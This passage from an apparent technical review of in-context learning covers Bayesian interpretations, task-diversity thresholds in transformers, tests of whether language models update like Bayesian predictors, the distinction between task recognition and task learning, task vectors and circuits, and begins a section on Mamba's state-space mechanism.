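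To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context and did better with more examples and with longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer got 60.2% right, a 16-layer one 84.7% and an LSTM 95.8%. A transformer trained on a single concept gained nothing from the examples. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

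Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This may still be consistent with Bayesian inference. Under the training distribution, a prompt is one continuous document, so even the exact posterior predictive can depend on the order of the examples.

Garg and colleagues' transformer could handle coefficients it had never encountered, which looks harder to reconcile with the failure on new concepts. But their transformer had trained on millions of tasks rather than five, so its prior was very different.

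### Two priors, one prompt

Take the numerical prompt again and suppose that each output has a random error with variance 1. If the slopes in training follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, then every slope is possible, but slopes near zero are more likely. Averaging over all of them gives ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{5 + 1} \approx 1.67$$

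The 1 in the denominator is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the slopes. The prediction for 3 is 5.0 instead of 6 because the prior pulls it toward zero.

Now suppose training contained only the slopes 1.5 and 3, equally often. Each slope's weight is proportional to e raised to minus half its total squared error on the examples. A slope of 1.5 gives 1.5 and 3 where the outputs are 2 and 4, so its total squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A slope of 3 gives 3 and 6, so its total is 1 + 4 = 5. The weights are therefore 0.535 and 0.082, or 87% and 13% after rescaling. The weighted average slope is about 1.70, and the prediction is about 5.1.

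Nobody could tell these two learners apart from one such answer. But if the same two pairs keep arriving, as they would from a slope of 2 without errors, the learners separate:

| Times both pairs have appeared | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the normal prior | 5.00 | 5.45 | 5.71 | 5.88 |
| Prediction with only slopes 1.5 and 3 | 5.10 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The learner with the normal prior approaches 6. The other settles on a slope of 1.5, which is closer to 2 than 3 is. More evidence can't move it to 2 because its prior gives that slope a probability of zero. Both learners follow the formula exactly, but only the one with the normal prior can learn a task that wasn't in its training.

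### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this contrast in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* to find out which prior a transformer acquires. They drew M tasks, each a set of eight coefficients, from a normal distribution and trained an 8-layer transformer on noisy prompts that used only those tasks. They compared its predictions with two formulas. One averages over the M training tasks, as in the example with two slopes. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal for new tasks from the normal distribution. The squared-error version of the log-loss argument shows that no predictor has a lower expected training loss than the M-task formula, however large M is.

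With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the M-task formula and performed poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The M-task formula also approaches ridge regression as M grows, but the transformer got close at a much smaller M, so it did far better on new tasks than it could have by averaging over its training tasks.

Additional training on the same tasks had opposite effects above and below a threshold number of tasks. Seeing more prompts per task made the transformer more like the M-task formula with up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), but more like ridge regression with 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, even though the M-task formula would have had a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, so it grew much more slowly than the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially.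 A smaller, 4-layer transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was averaging over training tasks that it remembered imprecisely. They used a formula that blurred each training task into a small bell curve. Even with the best amount of blurring, the formula did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

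They call the transformer's behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is right if the prior has to be the list of training tasks. But ridge regression is also a posterior predictive, and its prior is the normal distribution those tasks were drawn from. The experiment refutes the simple idea that a network learns the exact frequencies of its training tasks and averages over them. It also helps explain why the linear transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on very few tasks didn't match a gradient step. The best predictor for a short list of tasks is an average over that list, which usually differs a lot from a gradient step.

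*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can settle on a predictor with a higher loss as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A "memorizing predictor", which averages over the training tasks, has the lower training loss but has to store every task. A "generalizing predictor", such as ridge regression, is simpler. The paper treats training as Bayesian inference over these two predictors, with a prior that favors simplicity. More tasks make memorizing more complex and less advantageous, while longer training gives the difference in loss more weight. With three fitted parameters, this model closely predicted the outputs of transformers trained on linear regression, on classification, and on guessing the next ball drawn from an urn.

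The trade-off also explains why some networks, including some of Chan and colleagues', generalize early in training and memorize later. It suggests that even a network above the threshold could eventually memorize its tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers four times as long and saw no change in the threshold. But Wurgaft and colleagues find that the time before a network starts to memorize grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so memorization could start well after those experiments ended.

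### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data with their frequencies, so researchers can't calculate the model's posterior predictive directly and have to test for signs of it instead.

One sign is the rate at which a model improves with more examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a curve for this. In its simplest form, if task m has prior ρₘ and gives the correct answer a probability of Pₘ, then after n examples the model's probability of a correct answer is

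$$\frac{\sum_m P_m^{\,n+1}\rho_m}{\sum_m P_m^{\,n}\rho_m}$$

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.1 and gives correct answers a probability of 0.8, and the only alternative task gives them 0.2. The predicted probability of a correct answer starts at 0.26 and rises to 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 over the first four examples. In practice, the calculation also includes a fitted parameter for how much a model learns from each example.

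Arora and colleagues fitted several curves to the first 5% of the examples for small transformers trained on GINC, then used the curves to predict the rest. The Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative, a power law. The priors they recovered were roughly equal, as the true ones were. They also fitted the curves to seven language models with 1 to 405 billion weights, where the Bayesian curve's average error was 0.163 and the alternatives' errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. They acknowledge that because other curves fit equally well, they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian. Their fits suggest that instruction tuning lowers a model's prior for an unwanted behavior, but that the model can still pick the behavior up again from many examples.

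Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a stricter test, the martingale property. A predictor has this property if updating on data it generated itself leaves its estimates unchanged on average. For example, after one flip that lands heads, the Bayesian probability of heads is 2/3. If the predictor then generates the next flip itself, it gets heads with probability 2/3, which raises its estimate to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. The property must hold for any Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data, meaning data whose order doesn't matter.

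Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 a series of 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and checked whether the flips drifted. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 generated flips, although GPT-4 often didn't. There were more violations over 100 flips. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

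Failures over long runs are weaker evidence because small errors accumulate. As the researchers point out, a model that makes an error with probability p at each step makes at least one error in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 0.01, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. But the failures on bell-curve data occurred over runs of only 50 numbers, and the researchers had designed their checks to tolerate occasional errors.

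A better objection is that the test assumes exchangeability, which ordinary text doesn't have. Numbers listed on a web page may well follow a trend. A model that had learned the exact posterior predictive for such text could correctly treat the order of a list as informative, and so fail the test. But this defense makes the Bayesian claim much harder to check, because once order can matter, any sequence predictor is the posterior predictive of some distribution over text. The claim is then trivial unless someone specifies the distribution in advance, which is possible for GINC but not for GPT-4's training text.

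*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) defends a looser version of the claim. Every model tested started with a bias toward heads, and models without instruction tuning largely ignored a sentence stating the coin's true bias, but flips in the prompt moved their predictions in the right direction. When the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through a sequence, the best fit to the predictions was Bayesian updating in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ. The fitted values of γ ran from 0.31 to 0.91. Since the weights of past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), the models were using the equivalent of at most 1.4 to 11 flips.

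Forgetting old flips is sensible if someone may have swapped the coin, as had happened here. But a model that uses less than two flips' worth of evidence is hardly performing the inference in the textbook formula. This kind of forgetting also can't explain the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because it passes the martingale test. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the current weights are 2 for heads and 1 for tails, so the estimate for heads is 2/3. An imagined head changes the weights to 2 and 0.5 and the estimate to 0.8. An imagined tail changes them to 1 and 1.5 and the estimate to 0.4. Weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, the two new estimates still average 2/3.

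Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this worsens their predictions. By the log-loss argument, the extra loss is the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction. The researchers mixed a uniform guess into the models' predictions with 1% weight. After 256 observations, each with two possible outcomes, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion one. An extra loss of 0.020 bits means that the model typically gave the actual outcome about 1.4% less probability than the Bayesian prediction did.

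Almost any reasonable predictor does well after 256 observations, so results with little data are more informative. With little data, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline, since they give zero probability to any outcome that hasn't happened yet. In a harder test, on regression, Chlon and colleagues compared the 7-billion-weight model with a least-squares prediction that ignored uncertainty about the slope. With four examples, the model was closer to the full posterior predictive than to the least-squares prediction on 95% of the prompts.

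It is unclear whether larger models are more Bayesian. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable models from five families updated the probabilities of statements more coherently. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received coin flips one at a time over 100 turns. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were frequently overconfident, moving too far toward 0% or 100%. Together, these studies make exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable examples very unlikely in language models. They support the weaker claim that models usually move in the right direction and, in simple cases, end up close to the right answer.

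### What a network computes and how

Many researchers see the Bayesian account as a different kind of description, rather than a third mechanism alongside induction heads and gradient descent. They use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, which *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies to machine learning. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the hardware or software that carries them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the computational level with a cash register. Someone can know that it performs addition without knowing whether it adds in decimal or binary.

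On this view, the posterior predictive describes what a network computes, and the other accounts describe how it does so. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against assuming that a network applies Bayes' rule internally just because its behavior fits Bayesian inference.

For the numerical prompt with the normal prior, the correct answer is 5.0. A recurrent network could keep the running totals 10 and 5 and calculate 10/(5 + 1) × 3. Gradient descent could reach the same answer if the error included a penalty of w²/2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its predictions after the first three steps would be 3.0, 4.2 and 4.68, approaching 5.0. Neither method represents a prior or compares slopes. When the prompt contains letters instead of numbers, a statistical induction head comes close to the posterior predictive just by counting.

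So the Bayesian account is compatible with these mechanisms if it is only about predictions. A stronger version, in which the network contains something like a probability for each task and updates it as examples arrive, would compete with them. This version is plausible for a network with a short list of stored tasks. In the example with two slopes, the weights are exponentials rescaled to add up to 1, and attention computes its shares the same way. The stronger version is much less plausible for ridge regression, where a shortcut makes the list unnecessary. This picture fits well with Gibson and colleagues' finding that the same small transformer forms different circuits depending on how varied its training data is.

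Only experiments on a network's internals can test the stronger version. Chlon and colleagues looked for the part of Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors that tracks how often each outcome has occurred. Copying this part from one prompt to another moved the second prompt's prediction 88% of the way toward the first's, whereas copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model evidently uses the counts, but the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) requires only counts, so the result doesn't show that the model weighs one possible coin against another.

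The division into levels is less clean here than in the cash register example, because a purely computational description would miss two effects. First, Raventós and colleagues could shift the threshold by changing the network's size or the weight decay, so the training data alone don't determine which posterior predictive a transformer approaches. Second, Fu and colleagues' LSTM fit recent examples better than earlier ones, which a limited memory can explain but a prior over fixed linear functions can't.

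*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends resource-rational analysis, a method for working out what processes an agent would use if it made the best of limited resources. The trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues propose is an explanation of this type. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that Marr's levels can be applied to a trained network only trivially unless we have some interpretation of its internals.

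Some researchers present the accounts as rivals. Zhang and Xing contrast "optimal inference" with "implicit optimization". They prove that a simplified state-space model can learn to approach the Bayes-optimal predictor. But the advantage they prove comes from accounting for related errors, which an optimization method could also do.

If different mechanisms approach the same posterior predictive, this could explain why they behave alike, and a reply to Kim needs such an explanation. But the explanation groups in-context learners by their priors, which may not correspond to their architectures. A transformer and a recurrent network that both had the normal prior would move toward 6 as the two pairs repeated, while two transformers with different priors could end up at 6 and 4.5.

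## Recognizing a stored task and learning a new one

A network trained only on the slopes 1.5 and 3 can use example pairs to tell which of the two applies, but it won't learn a slope of 2 however many examples it gets. Researchers call this task recognition, because the network uses the examples to identify a task already stored in its weights. In task learning, a network works out a rule that its weights don't contain, as Garg and colleagues' transformers did with new sets of coefficients. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did some of each. If the two abilities depend on different mechanisms, then even "transformer that learns in context" could group two different kinds of thing under one name, as "jade" does with two minerals.

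### Examples with wrong answers

Interest in the distinction grew out of a surprising result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Min, Lyu and colleagues gave language models 16 examples of a task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and then replaced the labels with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, having each model predict either the label from the text or the text from the label. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models.

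Other changes lowered performance more. When the example texts came from an unrelated source, several models lost 3 to 16 points. When random English words replaced the labels, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points. So the models seemed to get the kind of text and the possible answers from the examples, and the link between each text and its answer from training.

Random labels are a mild test, because in a task with two labels about half of them are still right. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 90.3% right on average with true labels and 22.5% with every label reversed. Guessing would get 50%, so the model had mostly adopted the reversed meanings. Small models still answered according to the usual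 meanings, and the accuracy of GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

Min and colleagues' result held for nearly every model they tried, but most of those models had 13 billion weights or fewer. It failed in some larger models, so it isn't true of in-context learning in general, much as a finding about jadeite can fail for nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

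Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following reversed labels, which requires overriding their usual meanings. When every label was reversed, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while the accuracy of the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance.

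### Three conditions

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed three conditions to separate the two abilities:

| Condition | Label for "a delight" | Label for "a bore" | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | positive | negative | both |
| Random labels | negative | negative | task recognition |
| Abstract labels | 1 | 0 | task learning |

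In the abstract condition they also removed any wording that described the task, and they assigned the labels afresh for each prompt, because models tend to associate "0" with "negative". By their definition, a model that only recognizes tasks ignores which input goes with which output, so its prediction for a query x satisfies

$$P(y \mid x, \text{pairs}) = P(y \mid x, \text{inputs}, \text{outputs})$$

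They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest models beat chance (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model with eight examples), but accuracy hardly rose with size or with more examples. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and extra examples didn't help them. Large models improved steeply as examples were added, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with true labels.

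The two scores measure different things, since one grows with scale and the other doesn't. But the abstract condition may require less learning than its name suggests. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which of two possible ways the labels are assigned, whereas Garg and colleagues' transformer had to find 20 coefficients. Accuracy with abstract labels also rose less on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where models seemed to rely more on what they already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might match new patterns to concepts from its training, which would make task learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

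### A task in a single vector

Whatever a model gets from its examples has to reach the position where it gives its answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that for many simple tasks a single vector can carry it. They used the following procedure:

1. Give the model several examples of a task, such as "France → Paris", followed by a dummy query and an arrow.
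2. Save the vector that the model computes for the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a new query and an arrow, with no examples, and substitute the saved vector for the arrow's own vector at the same layer.

Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, injecting the task vector without the examples preserved about 80–90% of normal in-context accuracy. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The task vector plays the same role as the slope of 2 in the numerical prompt, because the model can compute it once from the examples and then apply it to any query. The vector can also override the examples. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet, injecting the vector for capitalizing made the model capitalize the query 77% of the time.

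Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. In GPT-J, they picked the ten heads (out of 448) that did most to restore correct answers when a prompt had shuffled outputs. They call the sum of these heads' average outputs on a task a function vector, which is a kind of task vector. Adding it raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% for prompts with shuffled outputs. These figures cover only the queries that the model got right with ten correct examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence asked what a word means, adding the antonym vector raised the share of answers that gave the word's antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

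Most of these tasks involve recognition. The vector for capital cities comes from examples about other countries, so it can't supply "Cairo" for Egypt, but it makes the model use what it already learned about Egypt. Todd and colleagues think that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out, partly because adding the vector at a late layer has little effect.

It is less clear whether a task vector can encode a new rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. In the numerical prompt, adding (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives (3, 6), which is also an example of doubling. One combined example can determine one coefficient but not 20, so if the conjecture is right, a single task vector of this sort could not encode the linear functions that Garg and colleagues' transformer learned.

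### Looking for each ability in particular heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tried to find separate heads for the two abilities. A language model has an output vector for every token, and a head makes a token more likely when its own output points the same way. Yang and colleagues give a head a high recognition score if much of its output lies in the directions of the task's labels. They give it a high learning score if that part of its output favors the correct label over the others:

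$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

Here a is the head's output, the w's are the labels' output vectors, and Pa is the projection of a onto their span. Suppose there are two labels whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. A head that adds 3 to both labels scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head that adds 1 to the correct label and subtracts 1 from the wrong one scores 1.4 on each.

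In Llama3-8B, disabling the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores reduced the share of answers that were among the task's labels, right or wrong, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads lowered that share by only about 10%, but accuracy by about 30%. The recognition heads were much the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied widely.

This is fairly good evidence for separate components, but Yang and colleagues use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. For Yang and colleagues, it means finding the set of possible labels, not using stored knowledge to choose among them. Their learning heads attend mainly to the query, so they might be applying what the model already knows about positive and negative reviews. One experiment counts against this, because disabling the learning heads barely changed accuracy when the researchers scrambled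 the letters of the example texts, even though the query was still readable. But a model that was already close to guessing would have had little accuracy to lose.

*Task Schema and Binding* (Chaeha Kim, 2025) divides in-context learning differently, into the type of task (such as naming a person's sport) and the particular pairings (such as Tim with basketball). In eight transformers, Kim replaced the output of a late feedforward layer with its output on another prompt. The benefit of the examples survived in full, on average, when the other prompt had the same type of task, but only 0.9% of it survived when the type differed. A small Mamba model showed a similar but weaker result. To transfer a pairing, Kim replaced the model's whole vector at one position, which worked 62% of the time. But the whole vector also carries the type of task, so the experiment doesn't show that pairings can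 change while everything else stays the same.

Recognition may involve more than one set of heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds little overlap between the heads that cause a model to perform a task and those that represent the underlying concept in the same way for open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The distinction between task vectors and induction is also not sharp. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which matter for tasks about abstract relations, and finds that their outputs can count as function vectors.

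### Do the two abilities compete?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through the training of several language models, using Pan and colleagues' random and abstract conditions. They compared successive saved versions of each model and counted the abilities as competing when one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. In some models this happened in more than half of these comparisons. Models that lost more of one ability for each gain in the other tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.591).

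These results don't establish that one ability holds the other back. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Model size could also explain part of the correlation, since Wang and colleagues found that competition was generally less intense in larger models of the same family, and larger models are usually better at in-context learning. To show competition, researchers would have to speed up or slow down one ability and measure the effect on the other. This is very hard in a large language model, but researchers have done it in a small transformer.

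### Four strategies in a small transformer

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten possible states, which can be thought of as letters. They drew the chains at random before training and kept them fixed. A network can memorize, by identifying which stored chain it faces and using that chain's probabilities, or generalize, by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. It can do either using how often single letters occur or how often one letter follows another, which gives four possible strategies.

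The sequence A B A C A B A illustrates the differences. Suppose training contained two chains. In one, A leads to B 80% of the time and to C 20% of the time. In the other, these figures are reversed. In both, B and C always lead back to A. The letters that have followed A so far are B, C and B, which makes the first chain four times as likely as the second. The strategies then predict the next letter as follows:

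| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single letters | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Generalize from pairs | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Memorize (from letters or pairs) | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The two memorizing strategies agree here only because single letters happen to distinguish these chains as well as pairs do. Memorizing needs less evidence than generalizing, since the network has already learned the training chains, but it fails on a chain that wasn't in training.

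All the networks started by generalizing from single letters. Those trained on few chains then moved on to memorizing, first from single letters and then gradually from pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs, the best strategy for new chains.

The networks that generalized from pairs used a statistical induction head. The networks that memorized from pairs used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, although it involves the whole network:

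1. The first layer turns each pair of neighboring letters into a code.
2. The attention in the second layer averages these codes over the sequence.
3. The last feedforward layer combines the average with the current letter and produces the prediction.

In symbols, with λ for the code, sₙ for the current letter and ψ for the last step,

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

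The code can't simply add a vector for one letter to a vector for the other, because the average would then depend only on how often each letter occurs and would lose the information about pairs.

The average φ is a task vector, and Gibson and colleagues tested it much as Hendel and colleagues tested theirs. They computed φ on a sequence from one chain and inserted it into the network while it was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the probabilities of the first chain. Probes also suggested that φ represents how probable each stored chain is, rather than how often each pair has occurred. This supports the stronger Bayesian account, in which a network represents the probabilities of different tasks, at least for networks that have memorized a list of tasks.

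### What sets the two thresholds

The switch from memorizing to generalizing came at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold by which circuit forms first. An induction head takes about the same amount of training however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Once one circuit predicts better than the other, the network relies on it more. They describe this with a simple mixture,

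$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

where the two terms on the right are the circuits' predictions and ϑ is the weight on the first. The training signal that reaches each circuit is proportional to its weight. If ϑ rises to 0.9, the second circuit's signal shrinks to a ninth of the first's, other things being equal, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Close to the threshold, training runs that differed only in their random seeds ended up in two distinct groups. Some formed an induction head fairly early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps.

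Two interventions tested this explanation. Slowing the learning of the first-layer attention that an induction head depends on roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feedforward layer the true identity of the chain, which made memorizing faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. A limit on what the network could store would not explain the first result, because the slowdown didn't change the network's design and so left its capacity the same. These experiments are much better evidence of competition than Wang and colleagues' correlations, though they concern one small network and one kind of task.

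The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network first generalizes and later turns to memorizing, which gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off between loss and complexity leads one to expect this. The time before it happens grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(7000 - K)^2}$$

so going from 5,000 chains to 6,000 makes the generalizing period about four times as long. Above 7,000, the network should go on generalizing however long it trains. The figure is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

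Gibson and colleagues think that this threshold comes from limited capacity. They built a simplified network with only the recognition circuit. Removing a layer from the part that turns φ into a prediction lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed it. The difficulty seems to be retrieving the right probabilities rather than telling the chains apart.

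### A recognition circuit that learns new tasks

The distinction between induction heads and task recognition heads doesn't fully match the one between learning new tasks and identifying old ones. When Gibson and colleagues trained the simplified network on enough chains, it also generalized to new ones, although it couldn't form an induction head. For this, φ needed about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of ten letters. The full transformer could also generalize to new chains when the researchers forced its second layer to attend equally to every position.

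The sequence A B A C A B A shows how this is possible. It contains the pairs AB and BA twice each, and AC and CA once each. If every pair has its own place in φ, the average is 1/3 for AB, 1/3 for BA, 1/6 for AC and 1/6 for CA. The current letter is A, so the last layer only has to compare AB with AC. Their ratio is 2 to 1, so B gets a probability of 2/3 and C gets 1/3, the same probabilities an induction head gives.

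With few training chains, the same circuit memorized them instead, even when φ had room for every pair. So the circuit can either recognize stored tasks or learn new ones, depending on its size and training data. A network can also learn new chains with either of two circuits, so function and mechanism don't correspond one to one. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads in Llama3-8B overlap mostly with recognition heads. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Gibson and colleagues' networks alone, though the narrower sense of "recognition" may explain some of the difference.

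By Polger and Shapiro's conditions, the two circuits look like different realizers of generalizing. The induction head takes the current letter and searches for earlier copies of it. The recognition circuit summarizes all the pairs before it uses the current letter. The circuits therefore have different limits. With 50 letters, φ would need about 2,500 numbers, whereas an induction head only has to tell 50 letters apart. If one transformer failed to generalize with a large alphabet, a researcher would have little reason to expect the same of a transformer that used the other circuit. A system can keep a running average without looking back at its input, so the recognition circuit may be possible in systems without attention. Gibson and colleagues suggest recurrent networks and chemical reactions.

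### Two kinds or one range

Some of the confusion about recognition and learning arises because researchers test for different things. Pan and colleagues test whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and outputs, while Gibson and colleagues test whether it relies on stored rules. A transformer that has memorized its chains from pairs still needs the order of the letters to tell the chains apart. Scrambling that order would impair the transformer, so it would count as a task learner on a test like Pan and colleagues', even though it can't handle any new chains.

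If recognition means relying on a stored rule, the Bayesian formula treats it and learning as the same calculation with different priors. Suppose a model gives the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" a prior of 0.99 and the reversed meanings 0.01, and that each example is four times as probable under the meanings it fits. After n reversed examples, the odds in favor of the reversed meanings are

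$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 4^n$$

The probability of the reversed meanings is 39% after three examples, 72% after four and 91% after five. For the labels 0 and 1, with equal priors, one example is enough to reach 80%. In this calculation, recognition and learning are two ends of a range, and a task's place on it depends on how strongly training favored some rules over others. Real models don't follow the calculation closely. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each label, and many still didn't adopt the reversed meanings.

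Intermediate cases also occur within a single network. Gibson and colleagues estimate that, above about 256 chains, the share of training chains that a fully trained network memorizes falls steadily as the number of chains grows, so a network can store some of its tasks and generalize on the rest. At the lower threshold, however, they found almost no intermediate cases, since a network either formed an induction head or did not. Training can apparently produce a sharp division even when the possible strategies form a range.

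Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, also treat recognition as a matter of degree. They rank words by how strongly a model's internal vectors at the labels point toward them, and score recognition by how highly a word for the task ranks, such as "capital" for pairs of countries and cities. They add a second scale for how closely any example resembles the query. When a model recognized the task but no example was similar, one example worked nearly as well as many. When it didn't recognize the task but a similar example was present, it copied that example's label. Without either, it tended to repeat the label of the first example. Copying a similar example's label is neither identifying a stored task nor working out a general rule, so even a range between those two doesn't cover it.

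The distinction is therefore most useful for describing what a network has stored and how much the network relies on it. It helps predict behavior but is a poor guide to mechanism. A network that has only memorized its training tasks should need few examples of those tasks and fail on new ones, whichever circuit it uses. The effect of wrong labels should also vary, with Min and colleagues' finding holding where a model relies on stored label meanings and failing where the labels have none.

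## State-space models and other systems without standard attention

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network must select what information to keep before it receives the query. This constraint could lead it to learn in context by a different method, in which case findings about transformers might not apply. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, is a good test case because researchers have compared both its behavior and its internal circuits with those of transformers.

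### How Mamba uses its state

Mamba treats each number in an item's vector as a separate channel, and each channel has its own state. In a slightly simplified form, a channel whose current value is u updates its state h and produces an output o as follows:

$$h_t = \alpha_t\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha_t)\,B_t u_t, \qquad o_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the channel keeps. The vector B sets where in the state the new value goes, and the vector C sets which parts of the state the channel reads. Mamba computes all three from the current item, a method called selection. For α, it computes a step size Δ and sets α to e^(−Δ). A step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state, so the network can nearly skip an unimportant item. A step size of 2 keeps about 14%, which nearly wipes the state.

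Suppose each pair in the numerical prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), 3 is a single item. If B equals the input x, the channel that carries the output y adds x × y to its state. If C equals the new input when the query arrives, the channel multiplies its state by 3. Without forgetting or rescaling, the output would be (2 + 8) × 3 = 30, as in linear attention. B corresponds to the key, u to the value and C to the query.

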